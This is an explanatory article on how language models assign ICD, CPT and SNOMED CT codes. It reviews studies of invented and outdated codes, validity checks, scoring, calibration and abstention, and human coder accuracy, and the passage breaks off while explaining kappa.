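# Abstention and calibrated confidence when language models assign codes such as ICD and CPT

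## What is a closed code set, and what can be checked about a code?

Clinical coders read a patient's medical record, most of which clinicians write as free text, and translate it into short codes from a published list. In the United States the codes are used mainly for billing, while health services elsewhere use them for statistics and planning. In *Automated Clinical Coding*, Dong, Falis and colleagues (2022) describe the purpose as producing information that is consistent and comparable between hospitals and over time. The work is slow. A coder in Scotland's National Health Service codes about 60 cases a day, at seven or eight minutes each, and there is usually a backlog. Researchers have tried to automate coding since around 1970, and many now use language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and generate text in reply.

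ICD and CPT are closed code sets. Each is a finite list of permitted codes, published in dated editions, and a code outside the list is invalid, however sensible it looks. This makes coding useful for studying a familiar weakness of language models, which can give false answers as fluently as true ones. Software can immediately check whether a code exists, but deciding whether it is right for a particular patient takes judgment, and trained human coders often disagree. It therefore matters a lot whether a model's confidence helps predict its errors, and whether the model can abstain when it is likely to be wrong.

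### Three code sets

ICD-10-CM is the American list of diagnosis codes. It has over 70,000 codes and is adapted from ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. Two federal agencies, the National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) and the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), issue the rules for using it, and federal law requires coders to follow those rules. The current rulebook, *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting FY 2027* (CMS and NCHS, 2026), is 121 pages long and applies from October 1, 2026 to September 30, 2027.

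A new edition of ICD-10-CM arrives every October, and a further update can follow in April. The latest edition added 190 codes, deleted 30 and revised four, according to ACDIS's *ICD-10-CM code set for fiscal year 2027 released*. Physicians Practice (2026), which counts 21 deletions rather than 30, reports that most of the deleted codes were each replaced by several more specific ones.

Current Procedural Terminology (CPT) covers what the doctor did rather than what the patient had. The American Medical Association (AMA) publishes it, and an independent editorial panel decides on changes. American doctors use it to bill for their services. The codes are five digits long, and one wrong digit can make a code denote an entirely different procedure, as Wang, Shangguan and colleagues (2026) point out in *CPTCoder*.

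CPT changes every January. The 2026 edition, in force until December 31, made 418 changes by the AMA's count. For 2027 the AMA lists 453, including 299 new codes and 80 deletions. The printed book can be missing codes that are already valid. Anesthesia Coding Alert's *Get a Head Start on These New CPT® Codes* describes immunization codes that took effect on July 1, 2026 but will not appear in print until the 2027 edition. Older datasets can also contain outdated codes. Wang and colleagues discarded 10,668 of the 49,341 hospital reports they prepared for their experiments, more than a fifth, for this reason.

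SNOMED CT is closer to a dictionary of clinical concepts, each with its own number. SNOMED International, which maintains it, describes it in *SNOMED CT April 2026 International Edition* (2026) as a common language for storing, retrieving and aggregating clinical data. It moved to monthly releases in 2022. National bodies build their own editions from the international one, with a lag. The US National Library of Medicine's *March 2026 SNOMED CT US Edition Available for Download* (2026) announced an edition based on January's international content.

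SNOMED CT concepts also go out of date. SNOMED International's *2026 Early Visibility Release Notifications* include a plan to replace concept 198609003, which stands for a complication of pregnancy, childbirth or the weeks after it, with clearer concepts.

### From the record to the code

For example, a doctor might record at a six-month check that a patient has type 2 diabetes with stage 3a diabetic kidney disease and takes metformin, a tablet that lowers blood sugar, as a long-term treatment.

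British guidance divides the coder's job into four steps: analyze, locate, assign and verify. An American coder looks up the diagnosis in the Alphabetic Index and then confirms the code in the Tabular List, which arranges codes by body system or condition. CMS and NCHS require both steps because the index does not always give the full code.

For this patient, the index leads to E11.22, "Type 2 diabetes mellitus with diabetic chronic kidney disease". A note under that entry in the Tabular List tells the coder to add a code from N18.1 to N18.6 for the stage of the kidney disease. The coder turns to N18 and finds stage 3a at N18.31. A note under N18 requires the diabetes code to be listed first. *Chronic kidney disease*, from the insurer Regence, gives the same two codes for a nearly identical patient.

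The metformin adds a third code. Under the official guidelines, coders assign Z79.84 to long-term use of diabetes tablets, even though this is a treatment and not a disease.

Some of the rules conflict with how people would ordinarily read a record. Suppose the doctor had listed type 2 diabetes on one line and stage 3a kidney disease on another, with no word connecting them. E11.22 would still be right, because CMS and NCHS tell coders to presume that the diabetes caused the kidney disease unless the record clearly states otherwise. Without that rule, a careful reader might treat them as separate problems.

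### Three checks, and only one simple lookup

A proposed code must exist in the edition in force, follow the coding rules, and have support in the record.

Checking whether a code exists only requires comparing strings, and Medicare, the federal insurance program, has automated this check for years. *Definitions of Medicare Code Edits* (2008) describes a program that compares every diagnosis on a claim with a table of valid codes. CMS replaces the table each year. Under the *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Annual Update to the Medicare Code Editor (MCE)* (2026), the newest table applies to patients discharged on or after October 1, 2026.

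Two codes fail this check for our patient. N18.3 is an outdated code. It was once the ordinary code for stage 3 kidney disease, and AAPC, a coders' association, recommended it in coding advice for 2015, but it has since been split into N18.30 (stage 3, unspecified), N18.31 (3a) and N18.32 (3b). N18.33 is an invented code, which looks like the next in the series but has never existed. The diagnosis lists that CMS publishes for its fiscal 2027 payment groups go from N18.32 straight to N18.4, and the current guidelines also give N18.30 to N18.32 as the range for stage 3.

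The lookup has to search only reportable codes, in the edition that matches the date of care. For example, N18.3 is still in the Tabular List as a heading above the three codes that replaced it, as a copy from the reference publisher Skyscape shows. Coders may report only full codes, not headings, so a program that searches the whole list for "N18.3" will find it and wrongly accept it.

Software can check some of the rules. CMS's *Detailed OPPS Program Edits* include automatic flags for a diagnosis that conflicts with the patient's age or sex. Other rules forbid pairs of codes. ICD10Check's *E11.22* reproduces notes that forbid using a type 1 diabetes code with E11.22. CPT has similar prohibitions, and Wang and colleagues turned them into a filter that drops the lower-confidence code from any forbidden pair.

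But many rules have exceptions that depend on the record. Two ICD-10-CM codes that normally exclude each other may appear together if the conditions are unrelated, and when that is unclear the coder has to ask the doctor. The rules can also seem to contradict each other. *Chronic Kidney Disease in a Patient with Hypertension Associated with Diabetes* (2026), from AHA Coding Clinic, the American Hospital Association's advice service, covers a case in which a coder had to write in for a ruling. The rules would normally link the patient's kidney disease to high blood pressure, but an exclusion note seemed to conflict with that.

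The remaining code, N18.32, is for stage 3b. It exists and may follow E11.22 without breaking any rule, but it is wrong because the doctor wrote 3a. Even an up-to-date code list cannot expose a wrong valid code like this one, so a person or a system has to read the record.

Under the official guidelines, coders must base the code on the doctor's statement of the diagnosis, not on the clinical criteria behind it. For example, stage 3b chronic kidney disease corresponds to a kidney filtration rate of 30 to 44, according to McLaren Health Plan's *Chronic Kidney Disease Coding Guidelines* (2025). If a laboratory report in the same record gives 42, a medically trained reader might well choose N18.32, the code for stage 3b. The coder may ask the doctor about a conflict but may not restage the patient. If the doctor had written only "stage 3", the right code would be N18.30, because CMS and NCHS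 rule out a specific code that the record does not support.

Some evidence suggests that capable systems' errors come more from judgment than from lookup. In *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding*, Yock, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave language models search tools for the index, the Tabular List and the guidelines, and blocked any code that had not turned up in a search. The models had looked up 74 to 95 percent of the wrong injury and accident codes in the Tabular List before submitting them.

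| Code | Meaning | Exists now? | Obeys the rules? | Record supports it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E11.22 | Type 2 diabetes with diabetic chronic kidney disease | Yes | Yes | Yes | Right |
| N18.31 | Kidney disease, stage 3a | Yes | Yes | Yes | Right |
| Z79.84 | Long-term use of diabetes tablets | Yes | Yes | Yes | Right; a missed code if left out |
| N18.3 | Kidney disease, stage 3 | Only as a heading | – | – | Outdated |
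| N18.33 | None | No | – | – | Invented |
| N18.32 | Kidney disease, stage 3b | Yes | Yes | No | Wrong valid code |

A missed code is hard for all three checks to catch because there is no code to look up. If a model returns E11.22 and N18.31 but omits Z79.84, every code it returned is correct. A program could flag E11.22 when it appears without a stage code, but the flag would sometimes be wrong. The coding firm HIA explains that E11.22 alone is enough when the doctor gives no stage.

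### Scoring a set of codes

A medical record can require several codes, and it doesn't state how many. Counting the diagnoses doesn't help much in working out the number. E11.22 covers both type 2 diabetes and diabetic chronic kidney disease, but the stage of the kidney disease needs its own code, and the patient's metformin adds a third. A model therefore has to decide whether each of 70,000 codes applies, and when to stop adding codes. This task is called multi-label classification.

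The usual way to score the result is to compare it with reference codes, the ones that human coders assigned to the same record. Say the reference codes are E11.22, N18.31 and Z79.84, and a model answers E11.22 and N18.32. Precision is the share of the model's codes that are right, here 1 of 2. Recall is the share of the reference codes that the model found, here 1 of 3. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

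F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 1/2 × 1/3 ÷ (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.4

Micro-F1 pools the codes from all records before this calculation. If a second patient has five reference codes and the model returns four codes, all correct, the total for both patients is six codes returned, five of them correct, against eight reference codes. Precision is 5/6, recall is 5/8, and micro-F1 is about 0.71. Averaging the two patients' separate F1 scores would give 0.64. The pooled score is higher because the second patient, who has more codes and a higher F1, counts more.

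Common codes also carry more weight in the pooled score, which can hide poor performance on rare ones. A conventional classifier that Yock and colleagues trained on hospital notes scored 0.66 on common codes and 0.23 on rare ones. The reference codes are also fallible. The same researchers warn that theirs include conditions the clinical note never mentions.

Deciding when to stop adding codes can matter as much as choosing them. Wang and colleagues tested a simple word-frequency classifier on 298 reports from a hospital outside its training data. When it always returned its three most likely codes, its micro-F1 was 0.39. With a confidence cutoff tuned on the earlier data, the same type of classifier scored 0.17.

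Micro-F1 also doesn't distinguish invented codes from real codes assigned wrongly. If the model had answered with the invented code N18.33 instead of N18.32, its score would still be 0.4. Medicare's software would reject N18.33, but N18.32 could pass into the bill, the statistics and the patient's history.

### Confidence and abstention

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches its observed accuracy. For example, 80 percent of the codes it assigns with 80 percent confidence should be right. A calibrated model can still make many mistakes, but a human reviewer could use its confidence scores to decide which codes to check first. The opposite case is confident invention, in which a model assigns a made-up or unsupported code with no sign of doubt.

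Abstention means declining to assign a code, or a whole record's codes, instead of guessing. Coverage is the share of cases a system answers, selective risk is the error rate among those answers, and deferral is passing the remaining cases to a human coder. Abstaining differs from choosing an "unspecified" code such as N18.30, which is a claim that the doctor did not give the detail.

Ordinary scoring only weakly encourages abstention. Suppose the model is sure of E11.22, unsure of the stage, and has overlooked the metformin. If it leaves the stage out, its F1 for this record is 0.5. A wrong guess lowers that to 0.4, but a right one raises it to 0.8. On average, guessing improves the score whenever the chance of being right is better than one in four. Tuning a model for F1 alone will therefore produce one that guesses stages even when it is probably wrong.

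## How often do models invent codes when they answer from memory, and why?

The simplest way to test a model's memory of a code set is to give it a code's official description, without a patient record, and ask for the code. Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues (2024) did this in *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders*, using the codes that Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York, had used over twelve months. There were 7,697 codes from ICD-9-CM (the American diagnosis list before ICD-10-CM), 15,950 from ICD-10-CM and 3,673 from CPT.

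OpenAI's GPT-4 did best, returning the exact code for 45.9 percent of the ICD-9-CM descriptions, 33.9 percent of the ICD-10-CM descriptions and 49.8 percent of the CPT descriptions. Meta's open model Llama 2 stayed below 3 percent on all three. These tests date from December 2023 and are now mostly of historical interest, but the researchers also sorted the wrong answers, which is more useful.

Most of GPT-4's wrong answers were real codes for something else. Codes that did not exist made up 2.9 percent of its wrong ICD-9-CM answers, 6.1 percent of its wrong CPT answers, and 18.5 percent of its wrong ICD-10-CM answers. Because about two-thirds of its ICD-10-CM answers were wrong, roughly one in eight of all its ICD-10-CM answers was an invented code. Llama 2 invented codes much more often, in nearly half of its wrong ICD-9-CM and CPT answers.

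GPT-4 usually got the beginning of a code right, and errors were most likely after the third character. In ICD-10-CM, the first three characters give the category, such as N18 for chronic kidney disease, and the rest add detail. Codes can have up to seven characters, and the longer ones were harder for every model.

These percentages count every code once, however rarely the hospital used it. Soroush and colleagues also drew samples of 200 codes in which common codes were more likely to appear, and GPT-4's accuracy on those samples rose to 75.5 percent for ICD-10-CM and 83.5 percent for CPT. A hospital would therefore have seen fewer errors than the unweighted percentages imply, and errors would have been more likely on its rarer codes.

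Some code sets are far harder than others. At the University of Udine, Lunardi, Roitero and Della Mea (2026), in *Probing the Intrinsic Effectiveness of Large Language Models for Medical Classifications*, gave eight open models the descriptions from five classifications. The models could not search for anything. Llama 3.1 70B had the best score on all five:

| Classification | Subject | Entries | Exact code returned |
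|---|---|---|---|
| ICD-10 | Diseases | 12,542 | 31.9% |
| ATC | Drugs | 6,799 | 28.0% |
| ICF | Functioning and disability | 1,374 | 6.3% |
| Gene Ontology | What gene products do, and where | 42,271 | 5.8% |
| ICD-11 | Diseases | 30,966 | 0.3% |

ICD-10 and ICD-11 are both World Health Organization lists of diseases, yet a model that can discuss a disease and recall its ICD-10 code may have almost no chance of producing the ICD-11 code. ICD-11 is newer, so its codes have had less time to spread through models' training text.

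Medical training doesn't seem to help much either. MedGemma 27B, which Google adapted for medicine, reached 7.2 percent on ICD-10, while Mistral Small 24B, a general model of similar size, reached 19.5 percent. *Performance evaluation of Meditron3-70B in medical coding*, by Galland-Decker, Usenbacher and colleagues, describes a test at Lausanne University Hospital in which another medical model coded 200 fictitious emergency cases. Doctors and nurses gave it good marks for understanding the question in 76 percent of cases, but rated only 2 percent of its answers acceptable for relevance and completeness.

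### Invented codes in hospital notes

Real coding starts from a patient's record, which is much messier than an official description. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer models on hospital discharge summaries: OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The dataset has 272 summaries, 68 of them set aside for testing. The models had to link each relevant phrase in a summary to the code for a SNOMED CT concept, whereas ICD coding produces one set of codes for the whole record. The test summaries have about 350 such links each.

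The researchers tried three versions of the task without retrieval. In one, they supplied the phrases and the model only had to code them. In another, the model also had to find the phrases. In the hardest, it also had to give each phrase's exact character position in the text. The first figure in each cell of the table below is the share of all the model's codes that did not exist, and the second is the same share with each distinct code counted once.

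| Model | Phrases supplied | Model picks phrases | Model picks phrases and gives positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 14.3% / 38.2% | 13.6% / 28.3% | 12.2% / 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.6% / 34.5% | 10.9% / 24.9% | 13.6% / 42.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% / 52.5% | 17.8% / 34.5% | 18.8% / 55.0% |

The two rates differ because models repeat real codes more than invented ones. Suppose a model writes 100 codes. Ninety are real, but only ten of those are different, each used nine times. The other ten are invented and appear once each. Ten percent of all the codes are invented, but half of the 20 distinct codes are. The first rate is closer to what someone cleaning up a batch of records would find, while the second gives a better idea of how unreliable a model is on less familiar codes.

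All three models invented more codes when the researchers supplied the phrases than when the models picked the phrases themselves. This may be because the researchers demanded exactly one numeric code for each supplied phrase and gave the model no way to decline, while a model that picks its own phrases can skip the ones it can't code. In the hardest version, the prompt told the model to write a row of zeros if it was uncertain, but Born and colleagues do not say whether they counted those zeros as nonexistent codes when calculating their rates.

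The models had the most trouble with short abbreviations for blood tests, such as MCV (the average volume of a red blood cell), RDW (how much the cells vary in size) and AnGap (the anion gap, a measure of the balance of salts in the blood). The two Claude models tended to make up strings that resembled SNOMED CT codes, or to give outdated codes. GPT-5.2 was more likely to switch to LOINC, a separate code set for laboratory tests and measurements. For MCV it sometimes gave 787-2, a correct LOINC code for that test, and sometimes 33728-7, the LOINC code for the maximum size of a tumor. Both count as invented codes here because neither has ever belonged to SNOMED CT.

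The models often invented codes for phrases that had a real one. For each model and version of the task, the researchers took the 100 phrases that most often got an invented code and looked for the same phrases in the reference codes. When the models had picked the phrases, between 50 and 81 of the 100 had a SNOMED CT code in the reference codes.

Between 3.6 and 4.7 percent of the distinct codes were outdated. These appear to be in addition to the nonexistent ones, since the researchers' check for existence did not exclude inactive codes. The models also mixed in codes from several extensions, which are additions to SNOMED CT that national bodies and companies maintain for their own use. Some came from Britain's National Health Service and some from Kaiser Permanente, an American health company. This happened partly because the prompts asked for SNOMED CT codes without naming an edition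 or a country.

Born and colleagues have a commercial interest in these results because they work for Emtelligent, which sells a competing coding system. They used that system to relabel the dataset before testing the language models on it. A further model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then removed the labels it classified as wrong. The researchers acknowledge that this process favors their product. The bias hardly matters for the invention rates, since anyone can look up whether a code exists. It matters more for the finding that real codes were available, and a lot for the accuracy results.

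Real codes that didn't match the reference were again more common than invented ones. When the researchers supplied the phrases, 45 percent of Claude Opus 4.6's codes matched the reference, about 14 percent did not exist, and the remaining 41 percent were real but different. For GPT-5.2, 56 percent were real but different. The relabeling may have caused some of these mismatches.

OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, which may invent fewer codes. Small models that a hospital could run on its own computers may do worse. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information* (2026) reports that some of these gave fabricated or partial ICD-10 codes, or an index number instead of the code.

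### What a check digit catches

SNOMED CT codes end in a check digit, a built-in test that ICD-10-CM and CPT codes lack. In 271057005, the code for measuring the anion gap in blood serum, the first six digits identify the concept. The next two, 00, mark the code as a concept rather than a description or a relationship between concepts. Software calculates the final 5 from all the digits before it. According to SNOMED International's *SCTID representation*, the check digit is meant to reduce mistakes from transcription and incomplete copying.

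SNOMED International's *Check digit* describes the calculation, which uses the Verhoeff algorithm. The algorithm transforms each digit according to its position, then combines the results in a way that depends on their order. The check digit is the final digit that brings the total to zero. Changing any single digit or swapping two different adjacent digits makes the code invalid, so a program can reject 271058005 without consulting a list.

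Checking the format exposes nearly all of the invented SNOMED CT codes. In Born and colleagues' tables, 96 to 99 percent of the distinct nonexistent codes broke a formatting rule, usually the check digit. Their conclusion instead gives the figure as roughly one-third. They may have used the wrong denominator, since malformed codes made up, on average, 36 percent of all the distinct codes the models produced, including the real ones.

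The failure rate is higher than would be expected by chance. A random check digit would be right one time in ten, so about 90 percent of made-up codes should fail. The models may often reproduce a real code with one digit wrong, an error the check always catches. Some of the strings that pass by luck may also be real codes for something else, which would count as wrong valid codes and drop out of the calculation.

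A check digit can't identify an outdated code or one from another country's extension, because both were issued with valid check digits. Even SNOMED CT codes must be looked up in the right edition to catch these errors.

Checking whether an ICD-10-CM or CPT code exists always requires looking it up, because an invented code can have the same format as a real one. N18.33, the invented kidney disease code, has the same form as the real N18.32, and any five digits look like a CPT code. Soroush and colleagues found that about 98 percent of GPT-4's wrong CPT answers had the right length, so a program that checked only the format would have passed almost all of them.

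One study suggests that models can't reliably check for invented codes themselves. In *Can Large Language Models abstract Medical Coded Language?*, Lee and Lindsey (2024) made fake ICD codes through small changes to real ones, such as altering the last digit. They mixed the fakes with real codes and asked eight models to give the names of the real codes only. Seven models left out none of the fakes, and GPT-4 left out 36 percent. When asked to point out the fakes instead, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 found 45 percent and the rest found 27 percent or less.

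The test was small, and most scores are consistent with only 11 fake codes. The paper's example prompt also treats A12.01 as real, although ICD-10-CM has no codes between A09 and A15. Still, the results give no reason to use a model from that period in place of a code list. Some models added general warnings that their answers might be wrong, but a warning on every answer doesn't help a coder find the wrong ones.

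### Why models produce codes that do not exist

Older coding software usually picks from a fixed list, so it can choose the wrong code but can't make one up. A language model writes a code the way it writes a sentence, one piece at a time. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next piece and picks a likely one. After "N18.3" it may give some probability to 0, 1 and 2, which all complete real codes, and a little to 3, which continues the series but produces a code that doesn't exist. Unless someone adds a check, nothing compares the finished string with the code set.

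The pieces are called tokens, and they can be whole words, parts of words or short runs of digits. The tokenizer, the program that splits the text, doesn't follow the structure of a code. Splitting text this way can hide how a word is spelled. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The model may receive the word as D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as eight letters. A related model that reasons step by step spelled the word out and correctly answered 1.

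Soroush and colleagues attribute part of models' difficulty with medical codes to tokenization, but they did not test this by changing the tokenizer. Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025) provide some indirect evidence in *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers*. They asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B for the seven-digit identifiers of terms in the Human Phenotype Ontology, a vocabulary of signs and symptoms. The models did better on identifiers that begin with 000, and the researchers suggest that tokenizers split these more predictably. But low numbers may also belong to older terms, which have had longer to appear in print.

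A model can work out a word's spelling by reasoning, but not a number it never learned. In the Udine tests, step-by-step reasoning raised Qwen2.5 72B's accuracy on ICD-10 from 3.1 to 17.6 percent but slightly lowered Llama 3.1 70B's. Born and colleagues found that extended reasoning lowered accuracy on their task, so they left it out.

The link between a code and its meaning is often arbitrary, and SNOMED CT is the extreme case. The numbers in its international edition usually follow the order in which concepts were added, apart from gaps, according to SNOMED International's *Item-Identifier Digits*. Medical knowledge about the anion gap therefore wouldn't help anyone work out its number, 271057.

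ICD-10-CM codes are partly systematic, and a model can learn the system without learning the arbitrary parts. In one example from Lee and Lindsey, GPT-4 explained T58.93XA as the toxic effect of chlorine gas, from an assault, at the first visit for treatment. The answer sounds informed because most of it is right, but T58 is the category for carbon monoxide. GPT-4 got the assault and the first visit right, and these come from the later characters, which follow a pattern that many injury and poisoning codes share.

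Even when a model has learned which description belongs to a code, it may recall the link in only one direction. Lunardi and colleagues also gave the models ICD-10 codes and asked for the official descriptions. Llama 3.1 70B got 2,131 exactly right, but it had failed to produce the code from the description for more than half of those (1,189). The researchers suspect the "reversal curse", a known weakness in which a model that has learned "A is B" can't give A when asked about B. Coding from memory requires going from description to code, so a model that can explain a code correctly may not be able to produce it.

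Models also give outdated codes because code sets are revised. A web page that recommends N18.3 for stage 3 kidney disease may stay online long after the code has been split, often with no mention of which edition it refers to. Training data can therefore contain old and new codes for the same condition, with little to show which is current. Stating today's date in the prompt wouldn't fully solve this, since the model would still need to have learned when each code changed.

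### Rare facts

Kalai and colleagues give a statistical reason to expect errors even if the training text contains no mistakes. They compare writing a valid answer with an easier task, judging whether a given answer is valid. Leaving out some correction terms, their result is:

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging

Half of the statements in the judging test are true and half are random false ones. The model accepts a statement if its probability of writing it is above a threshold, and otherwise rejects it. Any false statement it accepts is therefore one it is fairly likely to write. When it rejects a true statement, it is giving that statement too little probability, and the missing probability goes to other statements, mostly false ones if these far outnumber the true ones.

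A model that can't distinguish true statements from false ones at all will misclassify half of them, and the formula implies that almost everything it writes on the subject will then be false.

The correction terms are small when there are many false alternatives for each true statement and the model is well calibrated. Calibration here means that statements the model gives high probability appear about as often in its output as in the training text. Models tend to be well calibrated after pretraining, their initial training on large amounts of text, because the training method rewards calibration, but later training can weaken it.

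Some facts follow no pattern, so a model can only memorize them. The researchers use birthdays as an example. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The argument builds on an estimate by Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has logged 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20 in 100. Similarly, the number of facts that appear once in the training text indicates how many are missing from it.

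A SNOMED CT number is about as arbitrary as a birthday, so the theory predicts that models will fail on codes that rarely appear in print next to their names. Several studies support this. Hier and colleagues tested models on 18,988 terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology and 4,023 terms for parts of the cell from the Gene Ontology. The models gave the right identifier for about 9 percent of the phenotype terms and 17 or 18 percent of the cell terms. Around 40 percent of the phenotype terms had never been used to describe a disease in the ontology's database, and the models got only 0.3 percent of those right. They got 0.4 percent right among cell terms that had never been used to describe a protein.

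How often an identifier had been used predicted success far better than the term's length or its place in the hierarchy. Do (2024), in *Mapping Biomedical Ontology Terms to IDs*, found the same pattern for these two vocabularies and for protein accession numbers. Lee and Lindsey's models often recognized common ICD codes, such as G89.3 for cancer pain, but were consistently wrong about W56.01, which their paper lists as "struck by sea lion".

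But two of the studies found that how common a code is in practice made little difference. Born and colleagues estimated how often each SNOMED CT concept occurs in 100,000 discharge summaries and compared this with how often the models invented a code for it. The correlation was −0.04, which means there was almost no relationship. Lunardi and colleagues also describe real-world frequency as only a weak signal.

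These findings are compatible with the theory if accuracy depends on how often public text shows a code beside its name. Hospital records are mostly private, and doctors don't write SNOMED CT numbers in their notes. "MCV" must be among the most common abbreviations in hospital records, but it may rarely appear next to the right number in a model's training text. Coding advice on the web, by contrast, discusses common billing codes at length, which might be why frequency at Mount Sinai did predict accuracy in Soroush and colleagues' tests. None of these studies examined the models' training text, so this explanation remains a guess.

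The theory also leaves some things unexplained. The US government publishes all of ICD-10-CM online, so models have probably seen most of its codes with their descriptions, perhaps many times. When a model gets one wrong, the likely cause is imperfect memorization rather than a fact missing from the training text. Because the formula treats all errors alike, it gives a reason to expect wrong answers but doesn't predict what share will be invented codes rather than real codes for something else.

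When models give wrong codes, those codes tend to be closer to the right ones than chance would predict. Lunardi and colleagues measured this distance in the classification's hierarchy and found that wrong codes were significantly closer than random codes in 290 of 320 combinations of model, prompt, classification and direction. This makes the errors harder for anyone checking the output to spot.

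### Rewards for guessing

Models lack some codes because those codes are rare in their training data, but they could still decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never invent anything if it answered only from a table of known answers and replied "I don't know" to everything else. They argue that models guess instead because developers train and select them to do well on tests that reward guessing.

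Most such tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so even a guess with a 5 percent chance of being right scores higher on average than leaving a blank. Of the ten popular tests the researchers examined, nine score answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth can give partial credit.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold in the question and penalize errors to match. If the threshold is t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t ÷ (1 − t) points. With a threshold of 90 percent, an error costs 9 points. A model that is 80 percent sure of a code would then lose a point on average by answering:

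0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1

At 95 percent confidence it would gain half a point. Answering pays only above the threshold.

The coding tests have the same flaw. Soroush et al. and Lunardi et al. both measured exact matches, so a blank would have scored no better than an invented code. The prompts also encouraged guessing. Hier et al. told their models to return only the code, in a specified format. This makes it hard to know how much invention comes from the models' training and how much from the instructions. None of these researchers compared models trained with and without a penalty for wrong codes, which would directly test this part of the theory.

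## How accurate and consistent are human coders?

Anyone can check a model's code for an official description by looking it up, but no reference lists the correct codes for a patient's record. Researchers can only compare a coder's choices with another person's coding of the same record, which they do in two ways.

Accuracy is a coder's agreement with an auditor, usually an experienced coder or doctor, whose answer counts as correct. Reliability is the agreement between two coders when neither's answer counts as correct. For example, if two coders both forget Z79.84, the code for long-term use of diabetes tablets, when coding the patient with type 2 diabetes and stage 3a kidney disease, they agree perfectly but are both wrong.

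Poor reliability limits accuracy. Suppose two coders give different main diagnoses for 30 percent of patients, and each patient has only one right answer. At least one coder is wrong in each of those cases, so their error rates must average at least 15 percent.

### Accuracy against an auditor

*Systematic review of discharge coding accuracy* (2012) covers 32 studies from Great Britain. Most compared hospitals' codes with the patients' notes, and the median accuracy in those studies was 83.2 percent. Procedures were coded slightly more accurately than diagnoses, at 84.2 percent versus 80.3 percent. Accuracy ranged from 50.5 to 97.8 percent across studies, so the median is a poor guide to any one hospital.

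Median coding accuracy for the primary diagnosis, the main condition behind a hospital stay, rose from 73.8 percent in earlier studies to 96.0 percent in studies after 2002, when Payment by Results began to tie English hospitals' income to their codes. This gave hospitals a reason to code more carefully, but the two medians come from different sets of studies, so other changes may also have contributed.

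A later audit found more errors than you would expect from the 96 percent figure. CHKS's *The quality of clinical coding in the NHS* (2014) covers 8,990 episodes of care at 50 trusts, the organizations that run hospitals in England's National Health Service. The table shows the share of codes the auditors judged wrong.

| Type of code | Best trust | Average | Worst trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary diagnosis | 1.0% | 8.8% | 34.0% |
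| Secondary diagnoses | 3.4% | 11.4% | 39.3% |
| Primary procedure | 0.5% | 6.7% | 25.7% |
| Secondary procedures | 1.5% | 17.4% | 72.2% |

CHKS calls the middle figures means, but they are probably medians. It gives 7.0 percent as the overall average share of hospital stays whose price changed after the audit. An overall mean couldn't be lower than the averages for both the trusts it picked at random (7.1 percent) and those it picked because they seemed at risk of poor coding (9.5 percent).

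Forty of the 50 trusts were in the at-risk group, and half of each trust's sample focused on comorbidities (conditions a patient has alongside the main one), where earlier audits had repeatedly found problems. The results therefore probably overstate England's overall error rate, although the randomly chosen trusts did not do dramatically better.

The errors barely changed the total bill. Added together regardless of direction, they came to £633,016, or 4.1 percent of the value of the care, but overcharges and undercharges nearly canceled out, leaving a net error of 0.1 percent. A hospital's accounts can therefore look right even when roughly one code in ten is wrong. Those errors still matter to a researcher who wants to know which patients had diabetes.

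Tsopra, Peckham and Beirne (2018), in *The impact of three discharge coding methods*, found much lower accuracy in a smaller study of 107 consecutive hospital discharges. They judged accuracy against codes agreed by a senior doctor and a coder. When a coder worked only from the discharge summary, the short account that a doctor writes when a patient leaves, 70 percent of the diagnosis codes were inaccurate. When a coder also had the full case notes, 58 percent were inaccurate.

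The mistakes often affected payment too. The codes place each case in a group of similar cases, and the group determines the price an English hospital receives. The group was wrong for 42 percent of cases when the coder had only the summary, and for 31 percent when the coder also had the notes.

Coders at one hospital were probably not five or six times worse than the average in the national audit. The difference may be partly due to the standard used, since a senior doctor can recognize conditions that the notes only imply, while a coder has to work from what the doctor wrote. The patients were also medical inpatients, who often have several illnesses, so the coders had more chances to make mistakes.

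Accuracy also depends heavily on the condition. Paleczny, Osagie and colleagues (2024) reviewed 27 studies of injury codes from six countries in *Validity and reliability International Classification of Diseases-10 codes*. On average, the codes picked up 61.6 percent of the injuries that a chart review or a doctor's diagnosis identified, a measure called recall, or sensitivity in medicine. Precision averaged 74.9 percent.

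Recall was 96.0 percent for hand and wrist injuries but only 35.5 percent for self-harm, so a count of self-harm cases based on the codes alone would have missed nearly two-thirds of them. In several of the studies, doctors or other medical staff chose the codes, so not all of these errors were made by coders.

### Agreement between coders, and kappa

Some agreement happens by luck. If two people answer a yes-or-no question by tossing coins, they will give the same answer half the time. Kappa measures how far two coders improve on this:

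kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders decide whether each of 100 records mentions diabetes. They agree on 80, and chance alone would have produced agreement on 50:

(0.80 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.6

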